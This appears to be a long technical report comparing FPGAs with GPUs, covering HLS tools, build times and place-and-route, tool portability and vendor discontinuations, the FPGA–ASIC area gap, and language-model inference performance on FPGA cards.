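Supporters of HLS are right that a software programmer can now get a correct circuit from C, in principle without learning an HDL. But people turn to FPGAs for speed or efficiency, and they have no reason to continue if the circuit runs slower than the CPU. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on performance. HLS has helped hardware engineers more than software programmers because hardware engineers already understand ports and pipelines and can use it to avoid tedious work.

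More specialised tools avoid some of this. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* describes one called AutoSA, which needs only two pragmas to turn suitable C code into a systolic array, a grid of identical units that pass data to their neighbours. AutoSA handles matrix multiplication well, but only very regular calculations fit this pattern. AI coding agents can now choose pragmas too, which may matter more because they aren't limited to one type of calculation.

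### From circuit description to bitstream

Whether an engineer or an HLS tool wrote the HDL code, it still has to become a bitstream. The FPGA maker's software does this in several stages:

- **Synthesis** converts the code into a netlist, which is a list of lookup tables, flip-flops and hard blocks and the connections between them.
- **Placement** gives each of these a position on the chip.
- **Routing** finds wires and switches for every connection.
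- **Timing analysis** adds up the delays along every path from one flip-flop to the next, to check that signals arrive before the next tick.

If a path is too slow, the circuit may give wrong answers at the intended clock speed. Engineers measure this with slack, the time left over on a path, which is negative when the signal arrives late. Kachkachi (2026), in *Exploring and optimizing the Vivado Flow on large FPGA designs*, aimed for a clock of 160 MHz, which allows 6.25 nanoseconds per tick. One version had a worst slack of −0.42 nanoseconds, so its slowest path needed 6.67. *PACT* (2026) gives the formula for the highest safe clock speed:

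maximum clock in MHz = 1,000 ÷ (nanoseconds per tick − worst slack)

Here that is 1,000 ÷ 6.67, or about 150 MHz. Getting every path to meet its limit is called timing closure. Engineers can sometimes use a slower clock, but not when the circuit has to keep up with data arriving at a fixed rate.

Placement is hard because the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the number of blocks. Ten blocks can fill ten positions in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty blocks can fill twenty positions in about 2.4 billion billion ways. A real design has thousands to millions of elements, so no computer can check every arrangement. The software instead starts with a rough arrangement and improves it. The starting point affects the result, which is why *Vulnerability-Weighted Routing of Timing-Critical Nets for Configuration-Upset-Resilient SRAM-Based FPGAs* (2026) built each test design five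 times with different random seeds.

Routing adds another problem, because the chip has a limited number of wires and two signals cannot share one. Many routers use versions of PathFinder, an algorithm that Larry McMurchie and Carl Ebeling published in 1995. It gives every wire a cost and looks for the cheapest route for each signal:

cost of a wire = (base cost + history) × present congestion

The base cost usually reflects the wire's delay. The history grows each time a round of routing ends with too many signals on the wire, and the present congestion is higher when other signals are using the wire.

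Suppose the best routes for signals A and B both use the same wire, which has a base cost of 1. A's detour has a cost of 3, and B's has a cost of 5. In the first round the router allows sharing, so the wire's cost is (1 + 0) × 1 = 1 and both signals use it. The router then raises the wire's history to 1 and doubles the cost for any signal that would share it. In the second round the wire's cost for A is (1 + 1) × 2 = 4, which is more than the cost of its detour, so the router moves A, the signal with the lower-cost detour. B now has the wire to itself at a cost of (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 and stays.

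In a real design, moving A may overload another wire, and the router has to repeat the process over many rounds for many signals. The history term raises the penalty on wires that stay overloaded after each round, which helps to stop the router from swapping the same signals back and forth. But if the chip is nearly full, an arrangement without conflicts may not exist, or the router may not find one. The detour also lengthens A's path, so resolving a conflict can make the circuit miss its timing requirements.

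When a design misses its timing target, more computing time may not help. Kachkachi's prototype of a chip for reading out a particle detector used less than a fifth of the FPGA. He tried 260 combinations of Vivado's ready-made settings, and none reached 160 MHz, a target he had deliberately set far above the 40 MHz that the final chip required. He reached it only by changing the code to split one long path into stages with flip-flops in between, which also made the last build much faster. An HLS user may have to make the same repair to a circuit they didn't write, and *TimelyHLS* (2025) notes that HLS designs are especially likely to need manual tuning to meet their timing.

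### Build times and trials per day

The table gives build times from work published in 2025 and 2026, and how many builds fit into an eight-hour day if they run one at a time. *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) covers matrix multiplication on large chips from AMD and Intel, and *Coyote v2* (2025) covers software for running FPGAs in data centres.

| Source | Design | Time per build | Builds in eight hours |
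|---|---|---|---|
| Kachkachi, after rewriting the code | Detector readout | 13 minutes | about 37 |
| Kachkachi, best of the 260 combinations | Detector readout | 64 minutes | 7 |
| *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* | Matrix multiplication | 3–6 hours | 1–2 |
| *Coyote v2* | Networking with encryption | 4–6 hours | 1–2 |

Build times can also be unpredictable. One of Kachkachi's combinations took 16.5 hours to place and route, while most of the others he lists took under an hour. *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs* estimates that placement and routing can take up to three days on large chips, often without producing a usable result. None of the designs in the table takes nearly that long, but the estimate dates from 2019 and may refer to larger designs.

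By comparison, a CUDA programmer can often rebuild a small program in 30 seconds or less. At 30 seconds per build, an eight-hour day allows 960 trials, compared with one if each build takes six hours. With quick builds, the pace of work depends on how fast the programmer thinks. Slow builds hurt beginners most, because they learn by making a small change and seeing what happens. The dot product needed three changes after the plain version, so testing all four versions on the chip would take most of a working week at six hours per build.

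Two things make the comparison less lopsided. Engineers can run several builds at once, on several machines or overnight, as Kachkachi's 260 combinations illustrate. This works for trying out settings, but not when the result of one trial determines what to try next. HLS users can also do much of their tuning before the slow stages begin. Abi-Karam and colleagues report that the HLS step takes tens of seconds on average, and it produces an estimate of the number of ticks and the hardware required. The 520 ticks of the unrolled dot product would appear in that estimate in under a minute.

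However, those reports are only estimates. Abi-Karam and colleagues trained statistical models on finished builds, and these predicted final hardware use and timing better than the HLS tool did on most measures. A design that looks good in the tool's 30-second report can still prove too large or too slow when the build finishes six hours later.

### Ways around the wait

Engineers have found several ways to avoid a full build. One is emulation, which means running the design on an ordinary computer. The quickest form compiles the C code as normal software and checks only that the answers are right. A more detailed form, co-simulation, compares the C code with the circuit the HLS tool produced, tick by tick if necessary. Both catch mistakes early, but co-simulation is slow, for the reasons *Naviq* gives. Neither can establish whether the finished circuit will fit on the chip and meet its timing,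 so the final test still needs a full build.

A pre-routed shell reduces the work in each build. Most designs need the same circuits for communicating with the host computer, the memory and the network, so engineers can build these once and lock them in place. In 2013, Bacon and colleagues described Altera doing this. *Coyote v2* also lets users lock the networking and memory services, so they build only their own application. It reports time savings of 15–20%. This shortens a six-hour build to about five hours, which still allows only one per working day. But users have to accept the shell's connections and fit their application into the space it leaves free.

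Partial reconfiguration loads a new circuit into one region of a running chip, which makes switching between finished circuits much faster. In *Coyote v2*'s tests, switching took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, compared with 56 to 71 seconds for reloading the whole chip through Vivado. Each circuit still takes hours to build, however. The designer also has to fix the regions in advance, and crowded wiring limits *Coyote v2* to about eight to ten applications at a time. Switching is still too slow to imitate a processor. *LUTstructions* (2026) calculates that loading even an 8-kilobyte circuit through AMD's standard port takes 2,048 clock cycles.

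Overlays come closest to removing the wait. An overlay is a programmable processor, or something similar, that engineers build on the FPGA once. Users then write programs for the overlay, and these programs compile quickly because the circuit underneath stays the same. The MicroBlaze processor is a simple example. Other overlays have many arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them.

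An overlay adds a second layer of programmability on top of the FPGA's own. Its switches are built from the FPGA's lookup tables and wiring, so they take up space and slow the clock. In *Bottom-Up FPGA Reconfigurable Accelerator Overlay Generation*, Bouaziz and Fahmy (2026) rebuilt an earlier overlay system, OverGen, for a recent AMD card, and it ran at only 35–50 MHz. GPUs usually run at well over 1,000 MHz.

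Bouaziz and Fahmy's own overlays ran at 250–400 MHz. They analysed 17 programs, grouped those with similar structures, and gave each group's overlay only the units and connections that its programs used. They also used hard blocks wherever possible. On average, the programs ran about ten times faster than on OverGen and used about a twentieth as much of the chip.

These gains come partly from making the overlays less general. Each overlay can switch instantly between the programs in its group, and it can run a new program if it already has the operations and connections that program needs. Any other program requires a new overlay, and therefore another full build. An overlay flexible enough to avoid this would be much like an ordinary processor, but would have a slower clock and use far more silicon than the same processor made as a fixed chip.

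## Portability: whether code survives a change of chip or tool

An FPGA team that has spent months on pragmas and slow builds will want to use the result for years. One condition of organic growth was that existing code ran faster on the next chip. That condition combines three properties that people often treat as one. Source portability means that the same source code compiles for a different chip, or with a different tool, and still gives the right answers. Binary compatibility means that a compiled file runs on a different chip. Performance portability means that the code also runs well there without retuning.

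The C code for the dot product in the previous section is portable, because any HLS tool can compile it. But its speed came from pragmas written for AMD's tool. Altera, AMD's main competitor in FPGAs, uses different annotations. Compilers normally skip pragmas they don't recognise, so Altera's tool would probably still produce a correct circuit, but one that takes about 1,000 ticks instead of 134.

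The chips also differ in how they do arithmetic. On some Altera chips, a line of C that multiplies and adds floating-point numbers can run on a single DSP block. On AMD's XCVU9P, the same line needs several DSP blocks plus some lookup tables, because that chip's DSP blocks handle only whole numbers.

### How old CUDA programs run on new GPUs

Each generation of Nvidia GPUs has its own machine instructions, and machine code for one generation generally won't run on the next. Nvidia gets around this with the generic GPU instructions mentioned earlier, which it calls PTX. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes compiling in two stages, first from C++ to PTX and then from PTX to machine code for a particular GPU. Developers can include both the PTX and the machine code in the file they distribute.

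When a user starts the program, Nvidia's software looks for machine code that suits the GPU. If it finds none, the driver translates the PTX into machine code and usually stores the result for next time. A program from 2018 can therefore run on a GPU from 2025. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), programs built with CUDA versions as old as 2.1, from about 2009, still work on its Blackwell GPUs if they include PTX.

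Leaving out the PTX breaks this portability. In one demonstration, Nvidia compiled a short program to machine code for an older GPU, without PTX, and ran it on a newer card. The CPU's part of the program ran normally, but the GPU didn't print its greeting. No error message appeared because the sample code didn't check for errors.

PTX doesn't make all code portable. Since the Hopper generation, some features work on only one GPU design or a small family of designs, and code that uses them won't run on later generations even as PTX. Most of these features involve the tensor cores, so they matter for AI. Programmers who use them directly have to write an alternative version for other GPUs, but most programmers never need to, because Nvidia's libraries already contain the alternatives. PTX also doesn't help someone switch to an AMD GPU, because Nvidia supports it only on its own chips.

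### Why a bitstream fits only one chip

FPGAs have no shared instruction set that could play the same role. Each bit of a bitstream configures a fixed place on one model of chip. Even the next size up in the same family has a different layout, so the same bits would connect the wrong wires. Most manufacturers also keep their bitstream formats secret, which prevents other companies from writing software to convert the files.

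Publishing the formats would not make bitstreams portable, however. The closest FPGA counterpart to PTX is the netlist, but placing and routing a netlist can take hours and may end with a circuit that is too slow or doesn't fit. A GPU driver usually translates PTX in seconds, as the program starts. One CUDA program can therefore run on many different cards, but an FPGA developer has to build and test a separate bitstream for each FPGA model. Overlays can provide a stable layer, but they reduce speed and use more chip area, as described earlier, and none has become a common standard.

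Source code in Verilog or VHDL is more portable. A circuit that only does arithmetic will usually compile for another company's chip with few changes. Most difficulties arise where the design connects to memory, a network or the host computer. Engineers rarely design these parts themselves. They use ready-made circuit designs called IP cores, and the FPGA maker's cores work only on its own chips.

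Even an update to the design software can affect the cores. Intel's *Quartus Prime Pro Edition* (2025), the release notes for version 25.1.1 of the software for Altera's chips, lists 35 cores that users had to regenerate. Of these, 18 are named after a type of transceiver (a circuit for high-speed links) found on only some Altera chips. Regenerating a core is often quick, but users must then rebuild and retest the whole design. Moving to a chip with a different transceiver means replacing the core and adapting whatever connects to it.

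### Tools that Intel and Altera withdrew

Higher-level tools could in principle hide these differences. Intel, which owned Altera for about ten years, offered several, but it kept withdrawing them.

In July 2022, Intel's *Product Discontinuance Notification PDN2219* (2022) announced the end of the company's kit for programming FPGAs in OpenCL. Orders closed ten days later. Intel said it had a more modern replacement in oneAPI, a set of tools for programming CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs. Programmers use oneAPI through SYCL, an open standard that extends C++.

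Intel also had an HLS Compiler, which turned C++ functions into IP cores. By version 22.4, the compiler displayed a message recommending oneAPI, and Altera discontinued it in April 2024 (Altera, 2024).

Intel then removed FPGA support from oneAPI as well. It first moved this support into a separate package, then announced that the package would not be available from release 2025.1 onwards. The last release to include it dates from October 2024. Yet in April 2025, Intel was still telling users of the HLS Compiler to move to that package, in its *Quartus Prime Pro Edition* (2025) notes for version 25.1. Altera has also discontinued its own oneAPI add-on and now directs users to HLS IP Gen, a tool that was still in beta in August 2026, according to Altera's *HLS IP Gen (Beta)* (2026).

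| Date | Change | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Intel discontinues its OpenCL kit for FPGAs | oneAPI |
| April 2024 | Altera discontinues the HLS Compiler | oneAPI |
| 2025 | Intel drops FPGA support from oneAPI, starting with release 2025.1 | Altera's own tools |
| By July 2026 | Altera replaces the oneAPI FPGA tools | HLS IP Gen |

### What each move required

An OpenCL project has two parts, a host program for the CPU and kernels for the FPGA. Some changes to the kernels were simple. For example, to send data from one kernel to another, Intel has programmers replace `write_channel_intel(my_pipe, &write_data)` with `my_pipe::write(write_data)`. The old command was Intel's own addition to OpenCL, so this code had never been portable to other companies' chips, even though OpenCL is an open standard.

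The host program needed more work. Intel's *Migrating OpenCL FPGA Designs to SYCL* (2024) explains how to convert it and combine it with the kernels in a single source file. Teams with custom boards also had to replace their board support package, the layer that connects a kernel's circuit to the board's memory and the host computer.

Users of the HLS Compiler had to restructure their code for oneAPI. In the old compiler, a circuit that added two numbers took four lines of C++. *HLS i++ style IP generation with oneAPI for RTL IP integration*, a post by romabo, contains a oneAPI version of a similarly small circuit, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It takes about 100 lines, of which some 20 define the circuit and its connections. The rest choose a device, run a test and handle errors. A design for the old compiler would also have needed a test, so comparing 4 lines with 100 overstates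 the difference.

The new version also produced a worse circuit than romabo expected. The calculation should have fitted into one DSP block, but the finished build used none and did the arithmetic in general logic. An Altera engineer called this concerning, filed a bug report, and suggested a setting to shorten the circuit's delay, which the compiler had lengthened so the clock could run faster.

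Madhu-Raghupatruni, who had a fairly complex project to move from Intel's HLS Compiler to oneAPI, wrote in *Intel HLS migration to oneAPI* that neither the product page nor the forum had any migration advice or tools. Another user, Achim_the_key, wrote in *Deprecation Notice for FPGA Support Package for oneAPI DPC++/C++* of having recently begun the same move when the deprecation notice appeared. Support staff replied that release 2025.0 would remain supported "until further notice". More than eight months later, another user was still waiting for that notice and called it "a big risk" to adopt a tool that gets no updates.

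The move to HLS IP Gen should be easier, because it accepts SYCL code and most kernels should survive. However, it only produces IP cores, and Altera leaves users to build the system around them. With oneAPI, as Intel describes it, a programmer with a supported card could also produce a complete program that loaded its own circuit onto the card. The new arrangement suits hardware engineers, who often wanted only a core. A software programmer who relied on oneAPI to connect everything now has to learn how to do it or find someone who can.

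### Staying with old versions

None of these decisions stopped finished products from working. A circuit already running in a telescope or a factory doesn't need a new compiler, and a team can keep using an old version of the tools for years. Altera also supports its chips for a long time, and its *Extends Lifecycle Support for Several FPGA Families Through 2045* (2026) covers the Agilex, MAX 10 and Cyclone V families. The main exception is Agilex 7 chips with built-in high-bandwidth memory, which are among the Altera chips best suited to large calculations. They are excluded because that memory has a shorter life.

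Long-term chip support helps a company that makes medical scanners more than it helps a programmer who wants to build on other people's code. Old tools also keep their bugs. For example, Intel (2024) lists a known problem in oneAPI 2025.0 where the host program may read a result before the FPGA has finished writing it. One suggested workaround is to make the program wait up to five seconds.

Old boards can also tie users to old tools. Feng asked whether a board whose software required Quartus 21.2 would work with oneAPI 2024.2. An Altera engineer replied that it should, but that the next oneAPI release had removed support for Quartus 21.2.

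AMD's record looks steadier, since it has kept Vitis as its main toolset, but it also drops hardware. PC2, the computing centre at Paderborn University, runs supercomputers with FPGA cards. On 5 June, PC2 reported in *FPGA News* (2024), its log of changes that affect users, that Vitis 24.1 had arrived and no longer supported the Alveo U280, an AMD accelerator card. Six weeks later, PC2 warned that it would probably soon drop older versions of XRT, the software that lets a host program communicate with AMD's cards. U280 users could stay on an earlier version of Vitis, but to get later improvements they would need a different card and a new build for it.

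Nvidia retires old hardware too. Since version 13.0, its CUDA compiler can no longer build programs for GPUs older than the 2018 Turing generation. But Nvidia notes that programs built with earlier versions still run on every GPU the driver supports. Old programs usually run on new cards as well.

Forum posts come mostly from people with problems, so they can't show how common those problems are. A Dutch survey, *FPGA Innovation Research in the Netherlands* (Alachiotis, van den Belt and colleagues, 2025), provides slightly broader evidence, from questionnaires completed by nine companies that work with FPGAs and later interviews with several industry representatives. It found that vendors changed their tools so often that companies frequently built their own. The companies also found it hard to work with chips from different manufacturers, because each manufacturer had its own tools and way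 of working.

However, only two of the nine companies were dissatisfied with FPGA technology overall. The sample is very small, comes from one country, and includes only companies that had already chosen FPGAs. A company that gave up on FPGAs because of the tools would not have been included.

### Shared libraries and the cost of cores

A CUDA programmer who needs a matrix multiplication can call a function from one of Nvidia's free libraries, and the same call works on many generations of cards. FPGA code is harder to share. An IP core takes up part of the chip even when it is idle, and its author can't know how much space the rest of the user's design will leave. A core that meets its timing when tested alone may miss it on a crowded chip. Cores also differ in how they connect to the rest of a design. Altera's tools have long used its own standard, Avalon, while AMD's use AXI. Altera now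 supports AXI as well, but a core with only one of these interfaces needs an adapter to work with the other.

AMD publishes open-source libraries for Vitis, and the European Space Agency maintains a set of cores for spacecraft. But hardware designers have no widely used equivalent of the package managers that programmers use to download a library and everything it depends on. The Dutch companies asked for better software of this kind and for better IP cores. Most already designed their own cores for their products. That may be good business, but different companies may end up solving the same problem without sharing the results.

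Many cores from FPGA makers are free with the design software, but others need a paid licence. Altera sells some under separate ordering codes, and its download page for HLS IP Gen refers customers to distributors for prices. Altera's *Product Discontinuance Notification PDN0037* (2026) withdrew the codes for several cores, including some for Interlaken, a standard for fast links between chips, because Altera was moving to new bundles or newer cores.

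Paid cores make designs harder to share, whatever their price. If a student publishes a design that relies on one, other people must buy their own licence to build it. For a telecom company, the fee may be small compared with the engineering time the core saves.

### Open-source tools

Volunteers and researchers have written tools that don't depend on the FPGA makers. Yosys does synthesis, and nextpnr does placement and routing. The last step, producing the bitstream, requires knowing which bit controls which part of the chip. Where the manufacturer hasn't published this, enthusiasts have worked it out by experiment. They build a tiny design with the official software, change one detail, build it again and see which bits changed. They repeat this thousands of times to map the chip.

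The open tools best support small chips from Lattice Semiconductor, the iCE40 and ECP5 families. They also work, to varying degrees, with some chips from Gowin and Cologne Chip and some older AMD chips. Cologne Chip includes Yosys in its own official tools, so cooperation with a manufacturer is possible. In *FPGAs Need a New Future*, Wardman (2025) considers the open tools for Lattice chips easier to use than the official ones and urges Lattice to publish full documentation. A commenter on the article adds that people can use Yosys as a base for experimenting with new hardware languages.

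These tools offer much less to anyone who wants to compete with a GPU. The largest ECP5 has about 84,000 four-input lookup tables, while the XCVU9P has 1.2 million six-input ones. Yosys can produce netlists for some large AMD chips, but developers generally still need AMD's Vivado to finish the build. No mature open tool covers the whole process for the large current chips from AMD or Altera, including their high-bandwidth memory and fast network links. The memory and links are harder to map than lookup tables, and a wrong setting may show up only as occasional errors at high speed.

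The Dutch companies generally considered open-source tools unsuitable for professional use. That doesn't contradict Wardman, because a tool can be pleasant for a small design but lack the cores, accurate timing analysis and support that a company needs. Alachiotis and colleagues concluded that professional-quality, vendor-neutral, open-source tools would significantly increase industrial use of FPGAs.

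Many of the companies also wanted vendors to focus less on software developers and more on helping hardware designers work at a higher level. If FPGA makers follow this advice, they will please their current customers but may not attract new ones.

FPGA makers usually cite security and cost as reasons to keep their bitstream formats secret. A bitstream contains the customer's design, and a published format would make the design easier to copy or tamper with. This security argument is weak, since many FPGAs can encrypt their bitstreams, and enthusiasts have decoded several formats anyway. The cost argument is stronger, because a manufacturer that publishes a format has to document it, answer questions about it and perhaps deal with customers whose home-made bitstreams damage their chips. Secrecy also benefits the manufacturer commercially by keeping customers on its own tools and cores. Wardman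 adds that nobody outside these companies has enough leverage to make them change.

Nvidia's success shows that a company can keep its lowest layer closed and still attract programmers. Nvidia doesn't fully document the machine code of its GPUs, but it does document PTX and has kept it working across generations, so other developers can build on it, as OpenAI did with Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. FPGA makers could offer something similar without revealing their bitstream formats if they agreed on standard connections for memory, networks and host computers and supported them for decades. Each new chip would still need its own build, but programmers would no longer have to rewrite their code.

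## What reconfigurability costs and buys on AI models

FPGA teams put up with slow builds and changing tools because they can configure the chip as exactly the circuit they need. The programmable switches that make this possible take up space, slow signals and use power. AI models are a good test of whether the flexibility is worth these drawbacks, because researchers have run similar models on both FPGAs and GPUs.

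### The silicon cost of programmable wiring

Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, produced the standard figures. They took circuits written in Verilog or VHDL and laid out each one in full, once on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and once as an ASIC. Both versions used 90-nanometre transistors, so the differences came mostly from the FPGA's programmability. The table shows the average FPGA result as a multiple of the ASIC result. Delay is the time a signal takes on the slowest path, and switching power excludes the power a chip uses even when no signals are changing.

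| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay | Switching power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| The same, plus memory blocks | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| The same, plus multiplier blocks | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| The same, plus both | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

These averages hide a wide range. Among the circuits in the first row, the area ratio ran from 17 to 54.

Kuon and Rose traced the difference in area to the circuitry that makes connections programmable. In their model of another FPGA, the Xilinx Virtex-E, lookup tables and flip-flops occupied only 3.4% of the area, which fits DeHon's older figure of a few percent. An ASIC needs roughly that much space for the same logic, so the FPGA should be about 29 times as large (100 ÷ 3.4), which is close to the measured 35.

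The figures are nearly twenty years old, and both kinds of chip now use far smaller transistors. But FPGA signals still travel through switches, so the cause of the gap remains. The size of the gap depends on the circuit; multiplexers, which select one of several signals, are especially inefficient on an FPGA. The figures also exclude the circuits that connect a chip to the outside world, where Kuon and Rose expected a smaller difference in power.

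### What hard blocks change

The area ratio fell from 35 to 18 for circuits that used both memory and multiplier blocks, because these hard blocks are fixed circuits much like those in an ASIC. Kuon and Rose's best-case estimate was that it could fall to about 4.7 for a design that used every block on the chip. They assumed that large memory blocks are as compact as in an ASIC and that other hard blocks take twice the space. Hard blocks improved speed only a little, partly because signals still had to cross the programmable wiring to reach them.

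A hard block helps only if it suits the calculation. One of the test circuits, a decoder, multiplied 5-bit numbers, but the smallest multipliers on the Stratix II were designed for 9-bit numbers. The FPGA version was larger with these multipliers than with ordinary lookup tables. Customers also pay for hard blocks that their designs don't use, and the measured areas exclude those blocks.

AI designers face the same problem. The DSP blocks on AMD's recent V80 accelerator card don't directly support 8-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers, according to *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Both formats are common in AI. A designer who needs them has to convert the numbers or build the arithmetic from lookup tables, which loses some of the efficiency the hard blocks were meant to provide.

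Even with its hard blocks, an FPGA can do far less arithmetic than a GPU. He et al. list the V80 at 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 MHz, the clock speed of their design. They list Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, at 624 trillion, although both chips are made on 7-nanometre processes. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion.

### Memory bandwidth and the decode ceiling

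Language models run in two phases, and the amount of arithmetic a chip can do matters less in the second. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. It can work on many tokens (words or parts of words) together, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each weight (a number the model learned in training) that it fetches from memory. In the second phase, called decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token and does very little arithmetic with each one.

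Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the memory supplies data. For a single user, this gives a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A chip running a model with 8 billion weights in MXFP4, a compact number format, has to read 4.25 GB for each token. MXFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight, so the weights take up 8 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 4.25 billion bytes. AMD's Alveo U55C, an FPGA card from 2021, has high-bandwidth memory, stacked right beside the processor, that supplies up to 460 GB per second. The card therefore can't exceed 460 ÷ 4.25 = 108 tokens per second. The same calculation gives limits of 193 tokens per second for the V80 (819 GB/s), 455 for the A100 (1,935 GB/s) and about 1,880 for the B200 (about 8,000 GB/s).

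Real designs fall well short of these ceilings. *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model of this size, on a U55C and reached 36.8 tokens per second. Only some of the weights were in MXFP4, so the card read 6.73 GB per token, which lowers the ceiling from 108 to 68 tokens per second. The circuit ran at 185 MHz and could take in 2,048 bytes per tick, or 380 GB per second, which lowers the ceiling further to 56. Work that reads no weights, such as picking the next token from the model's scores, took 27% of the time and caused most of the remaining loss.

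Reconfigurability slows an FPGA's clock, which can leave much of the bandwidth of its expensive memory unused. On the V80, the design by He and colleagues ran at 250 MHz, so it could load data at only 250 GB/s, less than a third of what the card's memory can supply.

### Many users at once

A service with many users can decode for all of them together, which engineers call batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so with ten users, reading the same 4.25 GB produces ten tokens instead of one. Each additional user raises the number of tokens per second that the memory can support, until the arithmetic units can't keep up.

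The second limit is easy to estimate. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion operations per token. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic by 16 billion gives the most tokens it can produce for all users combined:

| | V80 (FPGA) | A100 (GPU) | B200 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ceiling for one user, tokens/s | 193 | 455 | about 1,880 |
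| Arithmetic ceiling for all users, tokens/s | about 1,560 | 39,000 | about 281,000 |
| Users needed to reach the arithmetic ceiling | about 8 | about 86 | about 150 |

The A100's ceiling is 2.4 times the V80's with one user and 25 times with a large batch. The B200's ceiling is about 10 times the V80's with one user and 180 times with a large batch.

These limits are idealised, and they omit the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. The chip has to read this cache for each new token, and each user needs a separate one, whereas all users share the weights. Long conversations therefore make memory bandwidth the bottleneck again, even in a large batch. They also fill the memory, and the V80 has 32 GB compared with 80 GB on the A100.

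Prefill resembles processing a large batch, because the chip uses each weight for many prompt tokens. At 16 billion operations per token, a 2,000-token prompt takes the V80 at least 1.3 seconds and the A100 at least 0.05 seconds.

### Tests on real models

In *FlightLLM*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on an Alveo U280, the card that AMD's Vitis tools later stopped supporting. A straightforward version of their design reached only 70% of the speed of Nvidia's V100S, a GPU from 2019. They then used the FPGA's flexibility in ways that a GPU can't easily copy. They removed many of the less important weights and built a circuit that skips them. They stored the remaining weights in three, four or five bits, depending on importance, and added a circuit that expands them to eight bits just before multiplication. They also kept intermediate results on the chip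 during decode. The finished design was about 1.2 times as fast as a V100S running optimised software.

Whether the FPGA beat the A100 depended on the GPU's software. Zeng and colleagues simulated their design on the VHK158, a newer FPGA board, and found it 1.2 times as fast as an A100 running vLLM and SmoothQuant, two common tools for efficient language models. But with gpt-fast, which came out in November 2023 and used 4-bit weights, the A100 generated 196.8 tokens per second, more than twice the simulated FPGA's 92.5.

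The FPGA did much worse in prefill than in decode. *HyCoInfer* (Huang, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) puts FlightLLM's decode time on the U280 at about 21.5 milliseconds per token, roughly the A100's level, and its wait for the first token at nearly 30 times the A100's. That gap is about what the difference in arithmetic throughput would predict.

He et al. accept that FPGAs have been falling behind GPUs. They found that an A100 with up-to-date software was 2 to 6.4 times as fast as leading FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. (Zeng et al. still reported that their simulated design was 2.9 times as energy-efficient as gpt-fast.) He et al. responded by replacing most of the multiplications with lookups in on-chip memory, since the V80 has 2.5 times as much of it as the A100.

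The method rounds each pair of inputs to the nearest of 64 stored pairs and each pair of weights to the nearest of 16, so a table of 64 × 16 = 1,024 entries can hold every possible result. Suppose the inputs are (6, 3), the nearest stored pair is (6, 2), and the weights are (1, 3). The table gives 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12, but the exact answer is 15. Retraining the model makes up for most of these errors but not all. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 33.1% to 30.8%.

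With this small model, the V80 decoded 1.10 times as fast as an A100 running it with 4-bit weights. It was also 3.29 times as fast from start to finish as AMD's MI210, a GPU from about 2022, but the MI210 lacked the optimised code that the A100 used. For a model with 32 billion weights, He and colleagues estimated that the V80 would drop to 0.8 times the A100's speed. A larger model would probably keep the A100's memory busy, which the small 4-bit model hadn't done.

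Two other tests used different precisions on the FPGA and the GPU. In one, *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3.2 1B with 4-bit weights on a U280 FPGA, using separate circuits for prefill and decode. The U280 decoded 1.64 times as fast as an A100 GPU, but the A100 used 16-bit weights and so read about four times as many bytes. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the FPGA from that of the compression.

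Liu (2026) went further in *SymbolicLight V2* and designed a model to suit the hardware. Many of the values inside this model are zero, and the FPGA fetches weights only for the nonzero ones. Skipping the other weights and the empty parts of the KV cache raised the speed of an Alveo U50C from 475 to 643 tokens per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU from 2025, reached 407 with the same model and used about nine times as much energy per token. However, the FPGA used 8-bit integers, while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers.

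Precision probably explains only part of that difference. In a separate test, also on an RTX 5090, 8-bit weights cut energy use by 12% and made the GPU slower. The model's size may matter more, because a model this small left most of the GPU's memory bandwidth unused. Its 194 million weights take up 0.78 GB at 32 bits each, so 407 tokens per second requires at most 316 GB/s, less than a fifth of the bandwidth available.

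Liu's figure of 643 also applies only when the FPGA generates all 128 tokens without interruption. When the host computer requested them one by one, as in a live chat, the speed was 232. And the model performs worse than a conventional one trained on the same budget.

### A new number format on an old board

MXFP4 is the best argument for reconfigurability. Number formats for AI now change faster than many data centres replace their hardware. Models typically used 16-bit numbers when the A100 appeared in 2020, 8-bit floating point followed in 2022, and the MX formats became a standard in 2023. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, now come with most of their weights already in MXFP4. A fixed chip from 2021 has no circuits for this format and cannot gain them, but Yang and colleagues added them to a U55C from that year by loading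 a new bitstream.

Each 4-bit MXFP4 number stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. It shares a power-of-two scale with 31 others, so a stored 3 with a scale of one eighth means 0.375. It is usually multiplied by a 16-bit BF16 number, because the values that pass through the model vary too much for 4 bits. A circuit for MXFP4 models has to multiply MXFP4 numbers by BF16 numbers, and also BF16 by BF16 for the parts of the model that don't use MXFP4.

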